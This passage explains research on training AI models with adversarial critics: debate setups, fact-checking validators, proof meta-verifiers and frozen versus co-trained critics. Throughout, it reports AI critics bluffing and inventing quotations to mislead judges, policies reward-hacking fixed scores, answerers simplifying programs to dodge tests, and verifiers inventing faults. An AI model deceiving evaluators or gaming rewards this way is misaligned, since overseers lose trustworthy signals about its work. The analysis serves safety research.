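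Critiques in the Qwen experiment could run to 768 tokens, several times DeepMind's limit of 150 words. Accuracy still rose, but it collapsed in DeepMind's runs with no limit. One possible reason is that the Qwen runs were short. The team's cost estimate assumes 100 training steps, and the critic might have done more damage in a longer run.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

In a post about the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic can be acceptable, since developers would discard the critiques after training. The critic is meant to test the answerer's first response as hard as possible, so it "may lie" without breaking the protocol. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. The resulting system is cautious and rewards only very convincing answers, so it fails some correct ones.

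The results partly support this view. The Qwen answerer became more accurate while its critic was misleading the judge. With DeepMind's weakened judge, peak accuracy was about the same whether or not the prompts told both players to mislead, even though the judge's verdicts were worse with such prompts. But the runs without word limits show that hacking by the critic can also ruin the answers.

The argument therefore depends on the answers continuing to improve, which is hard to verify without ground truth. The answerer's average reward falls when the critic wins more debates, whether the critic is misleading the judge or has become better at finding real errors. A developer could mix in some problems with known answers and monitor how often the judge rejects correct answers to them. This would show whether the critic is misleading the judge on those problems, though it might behave differently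 on others.

The two main objections to tolerating a dishonest critic are that false rejections weaken the training signal, because correct answers no longer earn much more reward than wrong ones, and that they may change how the answerer writes. If the answerer loses votes over quibbles about wording, it could learn to fill correct answers with caveats and special cases to prevent them. Users would see that padding even though they never see the critic. Neither experiment measured this effect on writing.

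The second objection is that the same policy plays both roles, so whenever an invented quotation wins votes, training makes the deployed model more likely to deceive in that way. This is more worrying because Kenton and colleagues use debate in the hope of preventing emergent misalignment, in which a model rewarded by mistake for one kind of bad behaviour becomes more willing to misbehave in general. Rewarding a critic for fooling the judge could be a mistake of this kind.

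The model might instead learn to use such tactics only when it plays the critic. If so, the honest-broker prompt could be worse than one that openly describes an adversarial role, because training with it rewards the model for disobeying an instruction to be truthful. DeepMind compared the critiques written under the two prompts but did not test whether the resulting models behaved differently outside debate.

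The evidence on whether a critic's deception spreads to other roles is indirect. DeepMind's answerers shared weights with a bluffing critic but didn't produce the invented reviews common in judge-only training, so the deception did not obviously spread to them. But policies that Wei and colleagues trained to win convictions in historical trials also fabricated more when they played sellers and nutritionists. That training had no second role that rewarded correct answers, so the result may overstate the risk in debate.

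Nobody has tested whether debate-trained policies deceive people more in ordinary use. Kenton and colleagues leave the effects on scheming, sycophancy and deception to future work. A good test would compare policies trained with ground truth, with the judge alone, and with debate using either shared or separate weights. The judge-only policy is a useful baseline because it also learns to deceive. If debate with shared weights produced more deception than debate with separate weights, training the critic would be the likely cause. Separate weights would double the memory, so developers have a reason to find out whether they help.

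### Changing the rules

Researchers have tried or proposed several ways to make misleading critiques less profitable:

| Change | Intended effect | Status in debate training |
|---|---|---|
| Word limits | Prevent the critic from winning through length | Tried at DeepMind |
| Warnings in the judge's prompt | Make the judge discount rhetoric | Used at DeepMind, but not tested separately |
| A final rebuttal for the answerer | Let the answerer respond to false claims | Tried at DeepMind |
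| Simultaneous last statements | Remove the advantage of speaking last | Proposed |
| Stronger judge | Make false claims easier to detect | Tried with untrained and trained critics |
| Penalty for an exposed spurious critique | Make bluffing costly | Proposed |

Word limits have the clearest effect, since accuracy collapsed without them. But they also restrict honest critics. In the DeepMind debate about minimising a product, the critic correctly said that the answerer's proposed minimum was unreachable because a cubic equation had only one real root at that value. Under the 100-word limit, the critic didn't prove this, so the judge had to work out why it was true. A weaker judge might have needed the proof.

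Accuracy was similar at all three word limits, so the tighter limits did no obvious harm on these problems. They could do more harm where a fault, such as a biased reading of many studies, takes longer to explain. A word limit also doesn't remove the incentive to bluff, as the invented quotations show.

The judge's prompt at DeepMind already included warnings to ignore persuasive language and assess the critique carefully, because the critic had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. In debates with a rebuttal, it also included a warning to ignore who spoke last. The critic's bluffs still misled the weakened judge. Only a run without these warnings would show how much they helped. Kenton and colleagues suggest that other rules in the prompt might work better.

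Giving the answerer the last word helped the weakened judge, which paid more attention to mathematical details when it could read a rebuttal. But a rebuttal can simply shift the advantage to the answerer. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, it improved the accuracy of the selected answers on programming problems and grid puzzles. On formal proofs, the answerer won more often with a rebuttal, but its accuracy fell. The main tests covered only 28 questions, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

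If both sides wrote their last statements simultaneously, the critic could no longer tailor its final attack to the answerer's closing defence. But it could still agree with the answer at first and condemn it at the end, because the answerer would not see the accusation before writing its own closing statement. Preventing this would probably require another rule for the judge to enforce, such as a ban on raising new faults at the end.

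A stronger judge slowed the critic in the Qwen experiment, and DeepMind's standard judge was harder to bluff than the weakened one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability. The critics in that study could agree with the answer and had not been trained to get answers rejected, so an opposing critic might require a more capable judge. Developers also can't always find a stronger judge, especially when they are training their most capable model.

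The team behind the Qwen experiment proposes a large penalty for the critic when the answerer shows that a critique is spurious. Suppose a bluff gains the critic $g$ in votes, the judge recognises it as spurious with probability $d$, and the penalty is $P$. Bluffing stops paying when

$$dP > g$$

If $g$ is 0.25 and $d$ is 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 0.5. But the judge will sometimes wrongly uphold a complaint against a critic that named a real fault. If that happens 30% of the time and the penalty is 0.6, an honest critic loses 0.18 on average each time it names a real fault. A critic that is unsure about a subtle error may therefore do better by staying silent.

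The penalty also gives the answerer an incentive to call every critique spurious, and the rebuttals from DeepMind's answerers already accused critics of misrepresentation. A judge that accepts invented quotations is unlikely to settle such disputes reliably, so the penalty would work best if something other than the judge could check whether the alleged fault was real.

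## Critics whose claims are checked

A simple text search can catch an invented quotation that a judge has accepted. The critic names one fault, and a validator runs this kind of check on it. The critic receives a reward only if the validator confirms the fault, so it gains nothing from tone, length or having the last word.

### Reducing many requirements to one

Wu, Zhang and colleagues designed *RLAC* for tasks in which an answer has to meet many requirements at once. Every claim in a biography should be true, for example, and a program should give the right output for every allowed input. Let $C(q)$ be the set of requirements for question $q$, and let $R(q,x,c)$ be 1 if answer $x$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. A correct answer meets all of them, so the answerer should maximise the average of

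$$\prod_{c \in C(q)} R(q,x,c) = \min_{c \in C(q)} R(q,x,c)$$

A product of ones and zeros equals its smallest factor, because both are 1 when every factor is 1 and 0 otherwise. A biography with 29 true claims and one false one therefore gets 0 whether the claim scores are multiplied or the lowest one is used.

Finding the minimum by brute force still means checking every requirement, but a critic that knows where to look can find it with a single guess. Wu and colleagues therefore train an answerer $\pi$ and a critic $\kappa$ on

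$$\max_\pi \min_\kappa \; \mathbb{E}\,[R(q,x,c)]$$

where the answerer writes $x$ and the critic chooses $c$ after reading it. This is the debate game with a test result $R$ in place of the judge's score $J$. A persuasive but false objection can lower $J$. It can lower $R$ only if the validator makes a mistake.

The new objective has the same solution as the original one only if the critic finds a fault whenever there is one. Real critics miss some. Suppose the validator confirms the critic's objection to a share $d$ of faulty answers and, by mistake, to a share $e$ of correct ones. The acceptance rates are then $a = 1-e$ and $f = 1-d$, so the value of being right is

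$$a - f = d - e$$

With $d = 0.6$ and $e = 0.05$, this is 0.55. The critic misses 40% of faulty answers, but the answerer still has a strong incentive to be correct.

A perfect critic could give a poor training signal at first. Before training, the larger model in the biography experiment made about 12 false claims per eight-sentence biography. A critic that always found a false claim would fail nearly all of these biographies, and the answerer can't learn from a set of answers that all fail. A critic that picked one claim at random would pass a biography with 12 false claims out of 34 about 65% of the time, and one with 3 out of 27 about 89% of the time, so it would reward partial improvement.

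### One round with a biography

The instructions for the critic in *RLAC* include a four-sentence sample biography of Albert Einstein, with a false birthplace in the second sentence. If the answerer had written it, a round of training would go like this:

1. The answerer writes ten biographies of Einstein. One is the sample, which gives his birthplace as New York City. Another correctly gives it as Ulm, in Germany.
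2. The critic reads each biography and returns a reason, a sentence number and the false claim in at most eight words. For the sample, it returns sentence 2 and "Albert Einstein was born in New York City".
3. The validator checks that sentence 2 really makes this claim. This step catches critics that attribute invented claims to the answer, a tactic that worked on DeepMind's weakened judge.
4. The validator looks up the claim in Wikipedia and finds that it is false. The critic receives 1 and the answerer 0.
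5. In the Ulm biography, the critic objects to the statement that Einstein developed the theory of relativity. Wikipedia supports the statement, so the answerer receives 1 and the critic 0.

The two biographies now form a pair for direct preference optimisation, with the Ulm version as $x^+$ and the New York version as $x^-$. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(x^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^+ \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(x^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^- \mid q)}\right)$$

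Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the answerer from before the update, $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward-model loss, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the update makes the Ulm biography 1.5 times as probable and the New York biography half as probable, the loss falls to 0.29 with $\beta = 1$.

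The critic's update has the same form, but it compares two critiques of one biography:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\kappa(c^+ \mid q,x)}{\kappa_{\text{ref}}(c^+ \mid q,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\kappa(c^- \mid q,x)}{\kappa_{\text{ref}}(c^- \mid q,x)}\right)$$

To provide these pairs, the critic writes four critiques of each biography. For the sample, $c^+$ is the objection to New York, and $c^-$ could be an objection to a true claim or to one the biography doesn't make. Training on these pairs therefore makes spurious critiques less probable, whereas debate makes them more probable whenever they win votes. The answerer and critic start as copies of the same model but have separate weights, so rewarding the critic doesn't directly change the answerer.

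### Fewer checks and slightly better biographies

Wu and colleagues trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. They compared their method with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact in every biography, and with ArmoRM, a reward model that scores the whole text without looking anything up. FactScore is the share of a biography's facts that Wikipedia supports. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on eight-sentence biographies:

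| Training | True facts | False facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic's main advantage is that it needs fewer checks. Training with it produced biographies with 0.8 fewer false facts than exhaustive checking did, but also 0.8 fewer true ones. It used 5.7 times fewer checks, because it needed four per biography, while FactTune-FS needed one for each of about thirty facts. For four-sentence biographies, which contain fewer facts, it used 4.4 times fewer. Quality improved more with the smaller Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.817 on eight-sentence biographies, against 0.775 with exhaustive checking.

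FactScore first fell from 0.653 to 0.641 while the critic was still raising minor or mistaken objections, then rose once the critic had learned to find real errors. ArmoRM did worst overall. On four-sentence biographies, it lowered Qwen3-8B's FactScore from 0.696 to 0.654, and Wu and colleagues describe its pattern of results as reward hacking.

When random labels replaced the validator's verdicts, Qwen3-4B ended at 0.607, slightly below its starting score of 0.619. Random labels make $d$ and $e$ equal, so the model gains nothing by being accurate. An opponent alone was therefore not enough to improve the biographies.

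The same fact-checking procedure supplied the rewards and measured the results. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, the answerer can learn to make more of them, which will also raise the final score. The gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiments had a similar weakness, though looking up a short claim in an encyclopedia leaves much less room for persuasion than grading an entire answer.

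### Programs with too many possible inputs

Checking every claim in a biography takes a lot of work, but checking a program on every possible input is usually impossible. In the coding version of *RLAC*, the critic reads a problem and the answerer's program, then proposes one input that it expects to make the program fail, without giving the expected output. The validator runs both the program and a reference program on that input and confirms a fault if the outputs differ or the answerer's program crashes. Neither the answerer nor the critic sees the reference program.

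The experimenters trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 2,000 problems, about 9% of the set that the comparison methods used. AceCoder-Rule rewards programs for passing the tests supplied with the problems, and AceCoder-RM uses a reward model trained on about 300,000 preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over nine scores from the public coding benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench.

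| Training | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| AceCoder-RM | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| AceCoder-Rule | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

The critic beat the supplied tests by only 0.9 points in one version and 0.7 in the other, a lead that a repeat run might change, and it didn't lead on every benchmark. More notably, it matched or exceeded the supplied tests with far less data, running 192,000 tests during training compared with 7.86 million for AceCoder-Rule. Wu and colleagues point out, though, that such tests take little compute to run and that the real obstacle is the number of possible inputs.

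The reference programs are a weak point. The problems came without official solutions, so the experimenters had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write them and kept those that did well on the supplied tests, with an accuracy of 99.7%. But the critic is most useful when it finds inputs that those tests don't cover, and the reference programs may be less reliable on such inputs. The instruction-tuned answerer started as the same model that wrote the references. If both mishandle an unusual input in the same way, their outputs match and the validator reports no fault.

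### Checking the faults that a judge reports

A mathematical proof usually has no final answer to look up and can't be run like a program. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to check proofs and added a second check on the faults that model reported. The verifier, a critique-first judge, lists the problems in a proof and then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

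They began with problems from mathematical competitions and had experts score a sample of model-written proofs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verifier for scores close to the experts':

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ the expert's. This leaves a loophole. If the expert gave a proof 0.5, the verifier can earn full reward by giving the same score and inventing a minor error to justify it. The training of the J1 judges, which depended only on the verdict, left their reasons unchecked in the same way.

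To close the loophole, experts also graded the verifier's written analyses. Shao and colleagues trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades to judge whether the faults in an analysis exist and justify its score. The verifier's reward then became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output follows the required layout. The next table applies the grading rules to a proof that an expert scored 0.5, assuming correct formatting and a meta-verifier that makes no mistakes.

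| Verifier's analysis | Reward from score alone | Reward with second check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.5 and names a real fault | 1 | 1 |
| Scores 0.5 and names one real and one invented fault | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scores 0.5 and names only invented faults | 1 | 0 |
| Scores 1 and reports no faults | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from a rule in the meta-verifier's instructions that an analysis reporting no faults counts as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. A verifier therefore loses reward for omitting a fault only if its score is also wrong. If it names one of three faults and gives the right score, it gets full reward. The second check discourages verifiers from reporting spurious faults but doesn't encourage them to list all the real ones.

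On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The verifier was trained to score well with the same meta-verifier that measured this improvement, so some of the gain could be reward hacking. New grades from the experts would be better evidence.

The scores didn't become more accurate, so the second check alone did not make them a better reward for proof writing. Its value lies in how Shao and colleagues used the reported faults.

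### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The first use was in training the policy that writes proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the proof and the assessment together:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}\big)$$

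$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{score}}$ now measures how close the policy's own score is to the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the grade for its written assessment. With correct formatting and no invented faults, the possible rewards include these:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Names the gap and scores it 0.5 | 0.62 |
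| 0.5 | Complete | 0.50 |
| 0 | Names the flaw and scores it 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Complete | 0.00 |

A policy that can't solve the problem still earns more reward by admitting it, and one that finds a flaw earns the most by repairing it. DeepMind's critic, in contrast, received no reward for conceding that an answer was correct. But the policy's reward depends on the verifier's judgment, so a flawed proof that the verifier accepts earns full reward if the policy also declares the proof complete.

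Shao and colleagues tried to keep ahead of this problem by retraining the verifier on the policy's new proofs. Expert labels became expensive as the errors grew subtler, so they automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times. When an analysis reports a fault, the second check runs several times, and a majority of the runs must confirm that the fault is real. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score assigned by any analysis, that score becomes the label. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. Proofs that fit neither case go to experts or are left out.

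Without the second check, repeating the analysis would cause more false rejections. Suppose each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a subtle flaw and a 5% chance of inventing a fault in a correct proof. Sixteen analyses would have a 97% chance of finding the flaw at least once, but also a 56% chance of inventing at least one fault in a correct proof. These figures assume that the analyses make independent errors. If the verifier misreads a problem in the same way every time, repetition won't help, and the second check may make the same mistake.

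In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but give no error rate.

The strongest evidence for the whole system comes from human graders. For difficult contests, the final model wrote 64 proofs of each problem, had each one analysed 64 times, and used the reported faults to revise the best proofs over up to 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proof. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs that fully solved their problems had passed all 64 analyses. These results make it unlikely that the policy had mainly learned to write convincing but wrong proofs. They don't show how much the second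 check contributed, because Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable policy without it.

### Recognising an error and getting it accepted

DeepSeek's verifier sets the score itself, so it doesn't have to convince a judge. That may be an advantage, because the critic in DeepMind's side experiment with reference answers learned to classify solutions well but was slow to learn to convince the frozen judge.

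Kenton and colleagues ran the experiment to find out whether the model was capable of more, because the critic's reward in their main debates had levelled off early. The model's success at classification suggests that it was. The bottleneck therefore seems to come after the critic recognises an error, either when it explains the error or when the judge responds.

If the judge's votes are noisy, a slightly better critique is hard to detect. When a typical vote is a coin toss, the share won in eight votes has a standard deviation of about 0.18. If one critique raised the chance of winning each vote by 0.05 over another, it would take about 100 sets of eight votes for each critique to tell reliably which was better. Collecting more votes would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't help with a stubborn judge that votes the same way whatever the critic writes. Varying the number of votes would therefore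 help to separate noise from stubbornness, the two explanations that Kenton and colleagues propose.

The other possibility is that the critic can tell a solution is wrong but can't show where. It might solve the problem independently and get a different number without ever finding the faulty step. Saunders and colleagues saw a similar gap on summaries, where a model's estimates of quality were more useful than its written critiques. Convincing the judge was also a broader task than attacking a solution, because the critic had to defend correct solutions too.

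A validator directly tests the fault the critic names, so it would help if the judge ignores good critiques, but not if the critic can't name the fault. Kenton and colleagues did not analyse the critiques from these runs in detail. Checking how often the critic named the real error in a wrong solution would show which problem was larger.

When experts can label some examples, training the model that sets the score looks more promising than training a critic to persuade a frozen judge. But it gives up the safeguard of a judge that stays the same throughout training, as DeepMind's did. In DeepSeek's procedure, each policy starts from the latest verifier, and later verifiers build on both the policy and the verifier, so a misconception can pass between them.

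### Limits of the validator

Many tasks have no validator that can check a critic's claims. An encyclopedia can confirm where someone was born, and a reference program can give an expected output, but neither can show that a literature review gave too much weight to a weak study. A language model can check such an objection, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does for objections to proofs, but that model is another judge with its own biases. Its advantage is that it only has to assess one named fault.

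Automatic checkers can also have loopholes. In an audit reported in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), models told to cheat found exploits in 22% of 1,860 tasks from AI agent benchmarks, and blocking one exploit often left others open. Those checkers decide whether a whole task succeeded, so the figure doesn't apply directly to validators that test one fault.

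A trained critic gains when the validator confirms a false fault, while the answerer gains when the validator overlooks a real one. In the biography task, Wikipedia may not mention a true but obscure detail. If the validator treats missing support as evidence of falsehood, the critic can earn reward by picking obscure details, and the answerer will learn to leave them out. In the coding task, an input that breaks the problem's rules could make two correct programs give different outputs. This would look like a fault unless the validator rejects invalid inputs. A critic searching for the worst case would tend to find such errors, so the rate $e$ could rise during training even though the validator hasn't changed.

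A perfectly accurate validator can still narrow what the critic looks for. The sample biography of Einstein also has a subtler fault. Its first sentence credits him with discovering the photoelectric effect, which Heinrich Hertz had observed earlier. Einstein's Nobel Prize recognised his discovery of the law that governs the effect. A quick lookup might miss this distinction, since Einstein, the prize and the effect often appear together. Objecting to the birthplace reliably earns a reward, so training would favour that kind of objection even if the critic had detected both faults.

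Suppose that 60 of 100 faulty biographies contain a wrong date and the other 40 mislead through emphasis and omission. The validator can confirm only the wrong dates. The critic gets no reward for describing misleading emphasis or omissions, so it stops describing them, and the 40 misleading biographies earn as much as good ones. As the answerer corrects its dates, the reward approaches its maximum, but those 40 don't improve. The answerer could also replace precise claims with vague ones that are harder to refute. That doesn't seem to explain most of the gain in the biography experiment, where the number of true facts rose, but a FactScore alone would not reveal a shift to vaguer claims.

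People could detect this narrowing by reading a sample of the answers that passed and recording every fault, including those the validator can't test. If the faults it can't test become more common as the reward rises, the answerer is shifting away from errors that the validator can catch. If they stay equally common, the critic has still improved the answers, but only in ways that someone knew how to check.

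## Whether the critic must be trained alongside the policy

A frozen critic misses the same kinds of errors throughout a training run, while a co-trained critic can learn to look for new ones as the policy changes. But co-training is harder. DeepMind's debate runs needed a quarter of the learning rate used in judge-only runs to stay stable, and a word limit to stop the critic from winning by writing more. A frozen critic would avoid both problems, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it works.

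### One more fixed reward

Let $\kappa_0$ be a frozen critic, which writes critique $y$ of answer $x$ with some fixed probability. Averaged over its critiques, the judge's score is

$$\bar{J}(q,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \kappa_0(\cdot \mid q,x)}\,[J(q,x,y)]$$

If the critic and the judge are both frozen, the judge's score, averaged over the critiques the critic could write, depends only on the question and the answer and stays the same throughout the run. The two together therefore act as a single frozen judge. This combined judge may be more accurate than the original judge alone, but if it scores some kind of wrong answer above correct ones, that error persists during training and the policy can learn to exploit it.

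In their post about the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will exploit that source's flaws unless something else in the training prevents this. They base the hypothesis on their own runs and don't offer a proof.

An example with invented numbers shows what a co-trained critic could add. Suppose the policy sometimes misreads a problem as an easier one, and a frozen critic points this out only 20% of the time. If the judge accepts 10% of misread answers when the critic points out the misreading and 95% when it doesn't, it accepts 78% overall. If it accepts only 75% of correct answers, the policy earns more reward by misreading. A co-trained critic would see more and more misread answers and be rewarded for pointing out the misreading. Once it did so 70% of the time, the judge would accept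 only about 36% of them, and correct answers would again earn more reward.

Training the critic can help because it finds critiques that the frozen critic would rarely write. Some of these expose real errors, but others are false criticisms that this judge accepts, and enough of them make the trained critic's reward worse than the frozen critic's. The benefit does not come simply from the critic continuing to change. If training found the most damaging critique of every answer, the reward would become $\min_y J(q,x,y)$, which is also a fixed function of the answer because the judge is still frozen.

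The argument also doesn't predict how soon a policy will find the flaws in a fixed reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes training with a frozen value model, a "critic" in the older sense of the word. In every run that stayed healthy, the model's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones showed no significant trend over 310 steps. A policy rewarded directly with the model's continuous score reached 29.2% on the 2026 AIME competition, compared with 25.0% for training supervised by correct answers. But every run with a continuous score later declined as the policy exploited the score's remaining length bias. Whether a frozen reward lasts for hundreds of steps can therefore depend on the form it takes.

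### Frozen critics in training runs

DeepMind's preliminary debates with frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic together with the answerer is essential.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from runs for which they give no figures. They don't name the frozen critics or say how well those models could tell right solutions from wrong ones. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics didn't help when they were no better than the judge at this task, and a weak frozen critic would fail for the same reason. The DeepMind result is a reason not to assume that any available model will work as a critic, but it doesn't show that a strong frozen critic would fail.

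*RLAC*, in which a validator checks the fault that the critic names, includes a more informative comparison. The experimenters repeated the biography training with the critic's weights frozen and kept the rest of the method. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on eight-sentence biographies:

| Critic | True facts | False facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
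| Frozen | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Co-trained | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The policy trained against the frozen critic scored slightly higher on FactScore. But its biographies had about two fewer true facts than before training, while the policy trained against the co-trained critic added about two. The experimenters regard the frozen critic's score as inflated, because the policy improved its precision partly by claiming less. A reader who only wants to avoid false claims might still choose that policy's biographies, which contain about one fewer false fact.

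The two critics differed more in the claims they challenged than the resulting biographies did in accuracy. Before long, about 81% of the claims that the frozen critic challenged were true, compared with about 60% for the co-trained critic by the sixteenth round. In the finished test biographies, roughly 82% of all claims were true with either critic. The frozen critic was therefore finding false claims about as often as random picking would, while the co-trained critic found them about twice as often. This comparison is rough because the challenged claims probably come from the training biographies rather than the test ones, but it suggests that the policy had little left to learn from the frozen critic.

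In the coding experiment, the share of the frozen critic's test inputs that exposed a real error also fell, from 42.3% at first to 33.9% after three rounds, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Improvement in the programs is unlikely to explain the frozen critic's decline, because the co-trained critic faced programs that were, if anything, slightly better. The frozen critic's inputs had become minor variations on earlier ones, and the policy avoided them by simplifying its programs without fixing the bugs.

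The gain in final accuracy is less convincing. Training raised the share of problems the policy solved at the first attempt from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the co-trained one. These figures match the paper's scores on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, so the co-trained critic's lead is two problems.

Co-training also requires more checks. It took four per biography, whereas a frozen critic would need only one to set the reward.

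### Selecting from a tree of debates

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) got a different result by simulating the effect of training without updating any weights. They sampled many answers and critiques, then calculated what would happen if each side increasingly favoured the ones that scored well for it.

For each question, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The answerer writes 50 answers, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning turned off, plays both roles. The critic's instructions forbid it to concede.
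2. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads an answer with one critique and predicts a single word, "yes" if the answer is correct or "no" if it isn't. The score is $P(\text{yes}) / (P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no}))$, so even small changes in the judge's opinion register.
3. For each answer, the critic makes a best-of-$m$ selection. It draws $m$ of the 50 critiques at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the lowest score. The answer's value is the average score that this selection gives.
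4. The answerer makes a best-of-$n$ selection from the 50 answers, keeping the one with the highest value.
5. Ground truth then gives the probability that the selected answer is correct.

The draws in steps 3 and 4 don't have to take place, because their probabilities follow from the rankings. If $N$ answers have ranks from 1 (lowest value) to $N$ (highest), best-of-$n$ selects the answer with rank $r$ with probability

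$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that every draw has rank $r$ or lower, and the second subtracts the chance that every draw ranks below $r$. For the critic, the ranking is reversed. With 50 answers and $n = 10$, the top answer has an 18% chance of being selected, and the top ten together have an 89% chance. Raising $n$ simulates more training of the answerer, and raising $m$ simulates more training of the critic, which only follows its prompt at $m = 1$.

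A tree with two answers and two critiques of each is small enough to work through by hand. The scores here are invented:

| Answer | Score with no critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Value at $m=1$ | Value at $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

At $m = 1$, an answer's value is the plain average of its two critiques. At $m = 2$, the more damaging critique has a weight of 3/4, because it is selected unless both draws are the other critique. The wrong answer's value is then 3/4 × 0.25 + 1/4 × 0.75 = 0.375.

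The answerer now makes a best-of-2 selection, which picks the higher-valued answer 75% of the time. Without a critic, the wrong answer has the higher value, so accuracy falls from 50% for a random choice to 25%, a small-scale case of reward hacking. With the prompted critic, the correct answer has the higher value and accuracy rises to 75%. Optimising the critic doubles the difference between the two values but doesn't change which is higher, so accuracy stays at 75%.

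Optimisation can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the correct answer's critiques scored 0.95 and 0.25, where the second was a persuasive bluff, and the wrong answer's scored 0.55 and 0.45. The averages would still be 0.60 and 0.50. But at $m = 2$, the values would be 0.425 for the correct answer and 0.475 for the wrong one, and accuracy would drop back to 25%.

### Results in three domains

The main tests used 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and ARC-AGI-1 contains grid puzzles. In miniF2F, the model proves theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

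| Test | Selection using the judge alone | Adding a prompted critic | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Accuracy falls as selection gets stronger | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises further |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises further |
| miniF2F | Signs of reward hacking | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls, although the judge is more favourable |

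The rebuttal probably did harm on miniF2F because the judge reads the Lean proof but can't run it. The answerer had instructions to defend the proof by stating what each command does or by giving a lemma's exact name. It could easily make false claims of this kind sound authoritative, and the judge couldn't test them.

Debate also gives the judge more text from a strong model, so some of the benefit could come from the extra computation. To test this, Arcadia Alignment generated new answers with a thinking budget as long as the longest full debate. Accuracy rose in all three domains. Debate still did better than extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking did better on miniF2F.

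Strengthening the critic from best-of-1 to best-of-10 barely changed accuracy in any domain, and optimising the rebuttals barely changed it either. The same was true with other debaters, including GPT-5.4-mini, with other open-weight judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly only some of the time. On LiveCodeBench, letting the judge reason before voting eight times improved accuracy without a critic but changed little else.

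This doesn't rule out a small benefit, because the confidence intervals allow for a modest effect in either direction. Stronger selection relies on fewer of the sampled critiques, so the estimates are noisier where the effect should be largest.

### A counterexample with the wrong number

Results also varied between questions, which the average doesn't show. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, mainly because it found specific inputs on which a program failed. On another question, optimisation lowered accuracy because the critic couldn't find such an input even in its best critiques.

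One published example shows how little the judge may check. The program has to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$, starting from the centre. Its formula, $NM(NM+N-1)$, gives 6 for two arms of length 1. A weak critique worked through this case and also got 6, and the program scored 0.59. When a strong critique claimed that the right value was 4, the score fell to zero.

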